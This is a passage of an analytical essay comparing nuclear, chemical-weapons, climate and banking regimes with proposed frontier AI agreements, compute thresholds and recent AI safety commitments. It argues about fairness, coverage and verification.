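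A later statistical study, *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation* (Kroenig, 2016), compared the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011 with other states' behaviour. It found no relationship between arsenal size and whether those states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether they gave sensitive nuclear help to others, or how they voted on non-proliferation in the UN Security Council.

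This is good evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which every cut in warheads makes other countries more cooperative, but it is weaker evidence about fairness. Knopf had already pointed out that non-nuclear states care less about the number of warheads than about policies that show whether the five nuclear-weapon states intend to keep them indefinitely. The United States could scrap thousands of obsolete weapons without changing what other states believe about its intentions. Security Council votes are also a narrow measure of cooperation, since only 15 states have a vote at any time and the five always do.

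Kaplow (2014) used data on violations of the non-proliferation regime and found strong support for the related idea that states' compliance depends on the regime's track record. But a state might lose faith in a regime because it doesn't work, without thinking it unfair.

If unfairness does harm the treaty, it probably does so by leading states to refuse additional obligations. Sechser (2000), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, thought that most countries would not build a bomb out of frustration at American hypocrisy, but that the United States still needed their help with export controls and sanctions. Brazil, for example, has kept its promise not to build nuclear weapons but has not accepted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Its 2008 defence strategy made new NPT restrictions conditional on disarmament by the nuclear-weapon states. Brazil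 also has a more self-interested reason to refuse the protocol, since it has enrichment technology that it would rather not show to inspectors. About 140 states have accepted the protocol despite the same inequality.

### Rejection from outside and from inside

The main duty in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is universal, since no party may carry out any nuclear explosion, but the treaty cannot take effect until 44 listed states have ratified it. The drafters chose states that had taken part in the final negotiations and that had nuclear reactors, according to IAEA lists from 1995 and 1996. They wanted to include every state that might be able to build a bomb, so that no state would have to give up testing while a capable rival stayed free to test.

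India objected to being on the list. Singh called the clause coercive and argued that it violated the rule that a treaty cannot impose obligations on a state that hasn't joined. This legal argument is not very convincing, because the clause did not oblige India to do anything. It gave India a veto, like each of the other 43 listed states. India's worry about political pressure was more reasonable. The treaty lets states that have ratified it meet to consider how to speed up its entry into force, and the holdouts could expect most of the pressure.

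More than 170 states have ratified the test ban, but it is still not in force. After Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, nine of the 44 required ratifications were missing, including those of the United States and China. India has never signed, although it declared a moratorium on testing after its 1998 tests. The list has protected states from being bound before their rivals, but it also lets any one of 44 governments hold up the treaty for everyone else.

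The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, set emission limits for industrial countries, which an earlier climate treaty had listed by name in its Annex I, and none for developing countries. There was a good reason for this: the industrial countries were richer and had caused most of the emissions up to then. But the list did not change automatically as countries' wealth and emissions changed. China became the largest emitter of carbon dioxide about a decade later and still had no limit. South Korea had none either, although it was richer than several of the countries that did.

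In July 1997, before negotiators had finished the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution against signing any agreement that limited industrial countries' emissions unless it also set limits for developing countries in the same period. The resolution also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, so we can't tell from the vote how many senators cared about fairness and how many about cost. For an American manufacturer with Chinese competitors, the two concerns were much the same. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush abandoned it in 2001. Canada withdrew a decade later, complaining that the protocol did not cover the two largest emitters.

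A class of states fixed by name or date can fail because states outside it want its privileges, as India did with the NPT, or because states inside it object to its duties, as the United States did with the Kyoto Protocol. An AI treaty could face both problems if membership in such a class carried both privileges and duties.

### Freezing today's AI leaders into a class

The most direct attempt to adapt the NPT to AI is the "NPT+" proposal, published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. It combines limits on the spread of advanced AI with norms on how states use it and ways to share the benefits. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that this is the only multilateral approach with a strong historical precedent for a powerful military technology. They found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of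 such a technology when they had no ready substitute for it. A treaty that lets the leaders keep what they have is therefore more realistic than one that requires them to give it up. Emery-Xu et al. are not certain that this approach would work for AI. They also consider verified restrictions on everyone and an international monopoly on advanced AI, and conclude that it is too soon to tell which approach is most feasible.

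NPT+ could define its leaders by date, as the NPT's 1967 rule does. A "frontier state" would then be one where a developer had trained a model above a certain level of capability before 1 January 2026. The United States would qualify, and so would China if the drafters set the level low enough. All other states would promise not to train such models and would accept inspections of their data centres, while the frontier states would promise to share the benefits and negotiate limits on their own systems.

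The other states would give up far more by making this promise than they did under the NPT. Robichaud notes that nuclear weapons have little military or political value for the vast majority of the treaty's members. A country can also give up the bomb and still generate nuclear power, because inspectors can tell a reactor from a warhead and can track the uranium. With AI, the model a government fears could well be the same one its hospitals and software companies want to use. Germany or India would give up a large industry as well as a weapon, and would depend on American or Chinese companies for access to the technology. Article IV's right to peaceful use has no easy equivalent for AI, so benefit-sharing would have to be much more generous and harder to withdraw.

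The line would probably also go out of date sooner. Nearly sixty years after 1967, only four states outside the five have nuclear weapons. The cost of training a model with a given capability has been falling quickly, and this would bring the forbidden level within reach of more countries. Inspectors would also have to deal with open-weight models, which have no close nuclear parallel. A frontier state that let a company publish a powerful model's weights would spread the capability to everyone at once, so the equivalent of Article I would have to forbid publication.

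A future cut-off date would be worse, because it would give any state close to the threshold a reason to hurry to cross it before the deadline.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many critics reject the comparison because AI is a general-purpose technology, mostly in private hands and hard to monitor. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, partly as a source of warnings. One warning is that regimes built around a club of advanced states risk dividing the world into permanent tiers. Another comes from the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. One of the reviewed works argues that the NPT became possible only later, when the two superpowers were vulnerable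 to each other and both wanted to stop further spread. If China believes it is behind in AI but catching up, it has little reason to accept a dividing line that would preserve the American lead.

A more basic problem with copying the NPT is that its inspections fall on states without nuclear weapons, because the treaty's main purpose is to stop new states from acquiring them. In AI, much of the danger comes from developers already at the frontier, whose systems might escape their control or help someone build a weapon. Inspections that covered Brazil but exempted California would miss that danger. Placing the heavier duties on the frontier states would make more sense for safety, but the treaty would then look more like Kyoto to the US Senate.

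The nuclear regime does contain one class that a state can enter by changing what it does. According to Wasil and colleagues, 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. The date of a country's first nuclear test is irrelevant, and India holds one of these seats even though it can never qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT.

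## One rule for everyone, and how states and developers are brought in

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets the same rules for every party, unlike the NPT, which privileges five states. Under Article I, no party may develop, make, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, and any party that has them must destroy them, along with the factories that made them. Fiji, the first state to ratify, took on the same duties as the United States and Russia. The convention opened for signature in 1993 and now has more than 190 parties, so it is probably the best precedent for an AI treaty with a single rule.

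### The same ban for states with and without stockpiles

Eight parties declared stockpiles totalling about 72,000 tonnes. They had to let inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch the destruction, and pay for both the destruction and the inspections. These duties applied to any party with chemical weapons, but only while it had them. Albania came under them after it found about 16 tonnes of chemical agent in old bunkers, and in 2007 it became the first to finish destroying its stockpile. The United States finished last, in 2023, eleven years after the final deadline.

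India, which had refused to join the NPT because it was discriminatory, was an original party to the Chemical Weapons Convention. It declared a stockpile that it had previously denied having, and finished destroying it in 2009. This is some evidence that India's objection to unequal treatment was sincere, though giving up chemical weapons was also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up nuclear ones would have been.

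The largest possessors of chemical weapons could also accept a single ban. The United States and Russia held more than nine-tenths of the declared stocks, but Washington and Moscow had already agreed in 1990 to stop production and destroy most of them. Both also kept nuclear weapons as a deterrent. This fits the finding by Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager that major powers have not clearly restricted a powerful military technology unless they had a ready substitute. A ban on frontier models would require the United States and China to give up something neither can easily replace. A duty to test those models would require far less, so the Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent for testing than for a ban.

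The OPCW then campaigned for the remaining states to join. Under a 2003 action plan, its officials approached governments individually, held regional workshops and helped to draft national laws. Membership rose from about 155 states that year to 188 by 2009. The convention also restricted trade in some chemicals with non-parties, so it is hard to say how much of the growth came from persuasion. A campaign of this kind works best on governments that have no strong reason to stay out. By 2025 the only UN members still outside were Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. Egypt has refused to join while Israel stays out of the NPT, and other governments suspect North Korea of having a large stockpile.

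### How American law brought inequality back

A state cannot join the convention and opt out of one of its articles, because Article XXII forbids such reservations. The United States nevertheless gave itself some exceptions through national law.

Any party can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another party's territory. The host may protect secrets unrelated to the convention, but it cannot refuse the inspection. The 1998 American law implementing the convention lets the president deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the president decides the inspection may threaten national security.

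The same law forbids inspectors to send samples collected in the United States to a foreign laboratory, so if they suspected the United States of making a nerve agent, an American laboratory would have to test the samples. The convention itself allows inspectors to use approved laboratories abroad, which makes it harder for a state under suspicion to influence the analysis.

These provisions were meant to protect trade secrets, which a sample from a chemical plant can reveal, and to help the treaty win the two-thirds majority it needed in the US Senate. The Senate approved it in 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions, one of which barred samples from leaving the country. Without such concessions the United States might well have stayed out, and the convention would have lost one of the two states with nearly all the weapons. But any government that wants to hide something can copy an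 exception that the United States has claimed. No member has yet requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows whether a US president would refuse one.

Something similar could easily happen to an AI treaty. Suppose the treaty gave international inspectors access to frontier models, and Congress then let the president turn inspectors away and banned model weights from leaving the country. China would presumably pass the same law, and the two governments with the most to inspect could each block inspections. The concern about weights is legitimate, since a stolen copy would be a complete working model. The treaty itself could address it more fairly by letting every party keep its weights at home and having inspectors run their tests on the developer's computers. A right to refuse inspections is harder to make fair, because even if every party had it, the states with something to hide would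 use it most.

### A rule imposed by the Security Council

Unlike a treaty, a decision of the UN Security Council can bind every UN member at once, because members promise in the UN Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council used this power on 28 April 2004 in Resolution 1540. A few months earlier, governments had exposed the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's network, which had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The existing treaties dealt mainly with governments and did little about private sellers or terrorists.

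Resolution 1540 forbids all states from helping non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Each state must also pass and enforce laws that ban such actors from making or acquiring these weapons, and control the relevant materials through measures such as physical protection and export checks. The resolution lets each government decide which laws are "appropriate" and "effective". A committee collects reports from governments but cannot punish anyone. More than 180 states have sent at least one report, but this count doesn't measure how many have good controls.

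The vote was unanimous, but several governments objected to the method. The Council usually responds to a particular crisis, such as an invasion. This time it had acted like a legislature, making general rules for every country with no end date, and only 15 states had a vote. India, which was not among them, warned that lawmaking by the Council could upset its balance with the General Assembly, where every state has a vote. Pakistan voted for the resolution but argued that a body whose five permanent members had both nuclear weapons and vetoes was a poor choice to oversee non-proliferation. The argument has merit, even though Pakistan had an obvious interest in limiting the Council's reach after the Khan affair.

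Supporters replied that the danger was urgent, that a treaty would take years to negotiate, and that the states most likely to harbour a smuggler might never join one. They also held an open debate before the vote and added a clause saying that the resolution did not change anyone's rights and duties under the existing weapons treaties. The urgency was a strong reason to act quickly, but it would equally have justified a resolution that expired after a few years unless states replaced it with a treaty. That would have given the other 176 or so governments a say in the permanent rules.

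An AI resolution on this model would bind every state in the same words, but the United States or China could veto it. It could bind Kenya, which has no frontier developer, against its will. A broad resolution is unlikely because the White House rejects a global regulator. A narrow one, such as one requiring every state to criminalise the theft of model weights, might have a chance because governments would still write their own laws, as Kratsios says they should.

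### Empty universality

An AI treaty has empty universality if nearly every state is a member but it covers almost no frontier AI. This can happen because a state with no developers gives up nothing by accepting a duty on them, so its government can sign to show goodwill. If 191 of the UN's 193 members joined a treaty on testing frontier models but the United States and China stayed out, the treaty would include 99 per cent of countries but hardly any of the relevant developers. A treaty between only the United States and China would cover nearly all of them. The number of members is therefore a poor measure of coverage. A better one would be the share of the world's most capable models, or of the computing power used to train them, that the duty reaches.

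The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans nuclear weapons for all its parties in the same terms. More than 70 states have joined, but none of the nine that have nuclear weapons. Its supporters hope to pressure the nine by stigmatising the weapons. This may yet work, but so far the treaty has not led any of them to dismantle a warhead.

Most parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had no weapons to destroy, but their membership was worth more than most states' membership in an AI safety regime would be now. Chemical weapons are fairly cheap, so many of these states could have acquired them, and many had chemical plants for the OPCW to inspect. Most states cannot currently afford to train a frontier model, but their promises could become valuable if training gets cheaper or if a developer looks for a country without rules for its next data centre. A small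 state with plenty of electricity might attract one, and its signature would be much easier to get now than after the developer had offered to invest there.

The Indian Express column warns that a regime without China would become a Western club and prompt a rival Chinese bloc with its own standards. It points to UN talks on cyber security, which began in 2004 and by 2015 had produced 11 norms, such as not attacking another state's critical infrastructure. The column concludes that states can agree on norms by consensus only when the main adversaries take part. The cyber norms were voluntary, however, so including both frontier powers, the United States and China, would solve the problem of coverage but perhaps result in much weaker duties.

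The column's proposal tries to avoid this by using several instruments. National law would bind developers where they operate, and internationally agreed capability thresholds would trigger tests. Only the most capable systems would face international verification, which would rely on monitoring computing power. Middle powers would build the structure first, and the United States and China could join later. It is not obvious why either would join, but the duties would already be in place if they did.

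### Four AI commitments

Governments and companies have so far made promises about frontier AI rather than treaties. Four sets of commitments matter most here:

| Commitment | Signers | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul, May 2024) | 16 companies at first and 20 by early 2025, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu | DeepSeek, Alibaba |
| A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (21 September 2026) | 22 leaders at launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission | The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India |
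| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (29 September 2026) | President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Microsoft, Amazon, all foreign developers |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (9 November 2026) | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral | The United States, China, Britain, Google, Meta |

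None of the four has a penalty for breach.

The Seoul commitments are the most specific about when a company should stop. Each signer promised to assess its models for severe risks and to set thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds. The companies agreed to publish their safety frameworks before a summit in Paris in February 2025. METR, an American research group that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks the following month. The other eight faced no penalty beyond criticism. Each company also chose its own thresholds, so the same promise could be stricter for some companies than for others.

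DeepSeek made no safety commitments at Seoul, but in December 2024 it and 16 other Chinese companies signed a separate, similar set through a Chinese industry alliance. This is better than having only one set that leaves out China, but neither group of companies can easily check what the other does.

In the September Call, governments make demands of companies that did not sign it. The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asks companies for pre-release testing and for enough access to let independent evaluators assess the risks. It also asks governments to share reports of serious incidents and to ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. This access matters for fairness because a state that cannot evaluate a model has to trust someone else's tests. But the Call is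 not binding and creates no testing regime (Hindustan Times, 2026).

Reports disagree about how many countries signed. The Finnish president's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch (*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Stanciuc's figure of 21 countries, given a day later, comes from the Dutch government's version. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) gives 22 countries, apparently by counting leaders.

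The organisers made the Call easy to join. InfoCom reports that they chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, favours a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but he left the form open to avoid putting off governments wary of the UN. He hopes that the United States and China will eventually sign. The Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch thinks this is the wrong priority. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued that a global agreement would take years, and that the EU and the United States could already hold the leading companies liable under existing European law and laws against hacking, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Enforcing those laws would be much more targeted and would reach most frontier developers without a new agreement, but it would do little about developers in China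 that do no business in Europe or America.

The White House accord addresses "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", as quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026), but only six companies signed it. Each is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor then makes its own assessment, and an independent board committee receives the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

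It is not entirely clear how firm these promises are. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, points out that the accord mostly says what companies "should" do, although it also describes the signers as "committed to doing this". Trump called it "morally binding". In practice, a company that breaks it risks only its reputation, since the accord gives the government no new power to fine anyone or block a model, according to Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’*. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the companies were already doing some of these things or had previously promised to. The accord is still a change for the administration, whose officials had distrusted the outside groups best placed to do the audits, Eastland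 reports.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Of the four, only the Paris Call assigns duties to both governments and companies, and those duties differ by role. The fullest account comes from the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, which draws on a statement by the French presidency. Developers promise to publish their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and to have a way to shut them down. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on liability for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. Both will work on a common evaluation method and put the non-sensitive results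 in a public repository. This division of duties is fairly uncontroversial, since only a developer can shut down its model and only a government can change liability law.

More governments attended the Paris meeting than endorsed its text. Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, citing the French presidency, names only six governments as signers. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* includes Japan among the endorsers, probably by mistake. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister had stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. The French statement included no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that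 he had nothing against its contents but that they would never work without regulators to follow them up.

Five of the six governments had already signed the September Call, so the Paris Call added only France. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, Google and Meta did not sign in Paris, although both had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier. Microsoft signed in Paris but not the White House accord. The companies may have had good reasons, but companies that can choose between pledges will tend to avoid the most demanding ones. A developer that signs and keeps a demanding pledge also gives an advantage to any rival that doesn't. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids part of this problem because members cannot officially choose which articles to accept.

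### Do voters care how many countries take part?

The best evidence comes from climate policy. For *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (2013), Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve surveyed about 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. They showed each person pairs of imaginary climate agreements and asked which one they preferred and whether they would support each. The agreements varied at random in six ways: the cost to an average household, how countries shared the costs, how many countries took part, the size of the emission cuts, the sanctions for missing a target, and who monitored compliance. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one.

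People were roughly 15 percentage points more likely to support an agreement with 160 of the world's 192 countries than one with 20. How countries shared the costs had a smaller effect. Respondents preferred agreements in which rich countries paid more than poor ones, or countries paid according to their emissions, to agreements in which only rich countries paid. The cost to their own household mattered most. A small sanction for breaking the agreement also increased support, which gives no reason to think voters would object to penalties in an AI agreement. The effects were similar in all four countries.

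Bechtel and Scheve suggest that people prefer broad agreements because they want others to do their share and doubt that a small agreement would work. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz's *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014) casts some doubt on the first reason. Their surveys, covering 26 countries, found little support for making a country's emissions cuts depend on what others did. People may therefore prefer broad agreements mainly because they expect them to be more effective.

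Every country emits greenhouse gases, so a climate treaty with 160 members will almost certainly cover more emissions than one with 20. But adding 140 countries without frontier developers to an AI treaty would add almost nothing to its coverage. Voters who care about effectiveness and understand this should prefer a treaty between the United States and China to one among 160 other countries. If voters instead care about everyone doing their share, or simply take a large number of members as a sign of success, governments could win support for an AI treaty that covers very little.

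Experimental evidence on AI addresses the question less directly. For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans and randomly assigned some of them to read messages about an AI arms race with China. They then asked about military investment in AI and cooperation with China, but did not vary the terms of an agreement. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to vary the number of members independently of whether the United States and China had both joined.

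## Thresholds that name nobody but catch a few

A treaty can cover the few firms that matter without naming them if it publishes a criterion that only they meet. Banking regulators have done this since 2011 for banks whose failure could damage the world economy. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the main financial centres, writes the scoring method, which names no banks. The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 governments created after the 2008 crisis, publishes the resulting list each November. The 2026 list has 29 banks.

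### How regulators score a bank

The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do and deliberately ignores how likely the bank is to fail. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* sets out five categories, each worth 20 per cent:

- Size: roughly everything the bank has lent, invested or guaranteed.
- Cross-border activity: what the bank owes and is owed outside its home country.
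- Interconnectedness: its dealings with other financial firms, and the securities it has issued.
- Substitutability: how hard its customers would find it to replace services such as payments and the safekeeping of securities.
- Complexity: its derivatives, its trading securities and the assets that are hardest to value.

The categories contain 13 indicators between them. For each one, supervisors divide the bank's amount by the total for a sample of large banks, made up of the world's 75 largest and a few others:

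Indicator score = 10,000 × bank's amount ÷ sample total

They average the indicators in each category (two of them count for half as much as the others in theirs) and then average the categories:

Overall score = (size + cross-border activity + interconnectedness + substitutability + complexity) ÷ 5

The Committee capped the substitutability score at 500 because it found that this category had a greater effect than intended on banks that dominate payments and safekeeping.

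Take an invented bank with total exposures of €2,246 billion. The sample's total was €112,282 billion at the end of 2024, according to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, so the bank has 2 per cent of it and scores 200 for size. Suppose its other shares are these:

| Category | The bank's share of the sample total, by indicator | Category score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2% | 200 |
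| Cross-border activity | 3%, 2.5% | 275 |
| Interconnectedness | 2%, 1.5%, 1.5% | 167 |
| Substitutability | 1%, 2%, and two half-weight indicators at 2% | 167 |
| Complexity | 3%, 1.5%, 1.5% | 200 |

The average is 202, above the cut-off of 130, so the bank goes on the list. A bank scoring from 130 to 229 must hold extra capital worth 1 per cent of its risk-weighted assets (its assets, with riskier ones counting for more). If those came to €800 billion, the bank would need another €8 billion, mostly shareholders' money, to absorb losses. The requirement rises to 1.5 per cent at a score of 230, 2 per cent at 330, 2.5 per cent at 430 and 3.5 per cent at 530. Banks on the list must also issue debt that can absorb losses, plan for their own failure and meet higher expectations from supervisors, according to the Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025).

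Every indicator is a share, so a bank's score can fall even if the bank doesn't shrink. The sample's total exposures were €66,313 billion at the end of 2013. If the invented bank had stayed the same size from then until 2024, its size score would have dropped from 339 to 200. *G-SIB denominators and scores dynamics*, a ten-year review by the Bank for International Settlements, found that the indicators grew more slowly in Europe and the Americas than elsewhere. The unchanged cut-off has therefore become easier for a slow-growing European bank to stay under.

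### The 2026 list and the supervisors' discretion

Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026) gives the full list, which breaks down by country like this:

| Home country | Listed banks | Extra capital |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 8 | 1% to 2.5% |
| China | 5 | 1% to 2% |
| France | 4 | 1% to 2% |
| Britain | 3 | 1% to 2% |
| Japan | 3 | 1% |
| Canada | 2 | 1% |
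| Switzerland | 1 | 1.5% |
| Germany, the Netherlands, Spain | 1 each | 1% |

Banks enter and leave the list of global systemic banks. Gandel (2026) reports in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* that China's Bank of Communications joined in 2023, while Credit Suisse and UniCredit dropped out. The list has had the same banks since, but this year BNP Paribas moved up a band and Japan's MUFG moved down one.

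The 2025 list, which had the same 29 names, included two-thirds of the 12 American banks in its sample but only about a quarter of the 19 Chinese ones. This isn't good evidence of discrimination against American banks, because the method is public and the Chinese banks left off the list include lenders with mainly domestic business, such as the Bank of Ningbo, whose failure would do less damage abroad.

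Supervisors can override the formula, even to add a bank that scores below 130. Under the Basel Committee's rules, such cases should be rare and need documented, verifiable evidence. To guard against favouritism, a supervisor needs a stronger justification to lower the requirement for a bank from its own country than to raise it. For a foreign bank, raising the requirement needs the stronger justification. An AI regime could easily copy this rule.

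In 2022 the Committee agreed to use this discretion for banks in the euro area's banking union, which share a supervisor. Supervisors calculate a second score for each of these banks, which applies 66 per cent of the reduction that would come from treating its business elsewhere in the union as domestic. This score can move a bank down by one band at most, according to the ECB. Finadium's *Fitch* reports the rating agency's view that BNP Paribas would benefit most. BNP Paribas moved down a band on the Financial Stability Board's *2022 list of global systemically important banks* (2022), although other changes in its business may have contributed.

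The Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the largest American banks, objected in *The Unlevel Playing Field Gets Even Steeper* that nobody had published a detailed proposal for comment and that the method was still unclear after the decision. The change itself has a reasonable justification, since a loan from New York to California doesn't count as cross-border either. The complaint about secrecy is stronger, because a published formula reassures outsiders much less if regulators can negotiate an adjustment to it in private.

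### The AI thresholds now in law

The best-known equivalent is in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

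The developer can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It has to show that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics, and if the Commission is not persuaded, the duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users. A developer designated this way can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission therefore has discretion on both sides of the threshold, as bank supervisors do, but the Act does not require stronger evidence from it when it decides in favour of a European company.

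California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses two thresholds. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP has some basic duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect in January 2027, follow the Californian approach closely. New York requires developers to report incidents within about 72 hours, and Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028.

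Governments elsewhere have settled on similar numbers. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes a South Korean decree and a Chinese standards framework that both use a reference point near 10^26 FLOP, and a draft bill in the US Congress with a comparable threshold. South Korea also considers capability and social impact.

Unpublished criteria may be worse than a published threshold. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the American advocacy group ARI, claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If so, a company whose model is blocked cannot tell whether the government would also have blocked a rival's equally capable model.

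### How many models are above each line

The research group Epoch AI counted only two dozen models above the European threshold as of the end of 2024, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). By June 2025, the group had identified more than 30. The first model known to exceed 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

Later figures are mostly forecasts. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 24 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026 and 81 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 by the start of 2027, which roughly agrees. For 10^25 FLOP, the first forecast implies about 77 models by the end of 2026 and 165 two years later. The European threshold probably covers about three times as many models as the Californian one.

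Counts by country are rougher, partly because many developers don't publish their training compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 "notable" models released in 2025 from the United States, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea, but some of these models are well below either threshold. Every model that has led Epoch AI's index of capabilities since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average.

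The numbers grow this fast because the AI thresholds are fixed amounts of compute, whereas a bank's score depends on its share of a total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months. A relative threshold would be more stable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* also tested a rule covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, and forecast that it would catch only 14 to 16 new models a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a relative definition too, counting a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art.

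A relative threshold suits banks better than AI. If other banks grow, the failure of a bank that stays the same size matters less to the world economy. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen remains just as dangerous after ten better models come out, unless defences have improved. A relative rule would lift the duty anyway.

### The ICT4Peace proposal

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, applies the banking model to an AI treaty. The treaty's binding rules would cover only loss of human control over AI and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm, and governments would keep full control over everything else. The rules would apply to systems trained with between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP that have also demonstrated capability well beyond the previous state of the art. A UN scientific panel would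 review the threshold regularly.

Stauffacher argues that "safety rules should follow what systems can do, not who built them". American, Chinese, European and open models would all face the same test, and this is supposed to make the treaty negotiable between rivals. The principle is attractive, and it is a better answer than any list of companies to China's objection to being singled out.

The proposed threshold doesn't quite follow the principle, though. Training compute measures what a developer put into a system, and a system has to meet both the compute and capability tests before any duty applies. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore be exempt however dangerous it was. The capability test is also flawed because it requires a model to be well beyond the previous state of the art. It could cover the first developer to reach a dangerous level but miss the second, whose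 model is just as dangerous. Drafters could fix the capability test by naming the dangerous capabilities and dropping the comparison with earlier models.

The choice of number is also fairly arbitrary. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which specify compute thresholds. These four would prohibit training above levels that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a thousand. The proposals have different aims, but a government that dislikes one threshold can find experts who chose another.

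### Should the trigger be the model or the firm?

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that regulation be triggered by characteristics of the developer rather than the model. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They accept the use of proxies, but think training compute is a bad one and getting worse.

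The main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, the same month that California's governor vetoed an earlier bill with a 10^26 FLOP threshold. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason before answering, and it did better the longer it could think. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly below the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that no existing regime attaches duties to inference, the computing a model uses when it runs. It cites three other ways to get frontier capability from below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a trained model.

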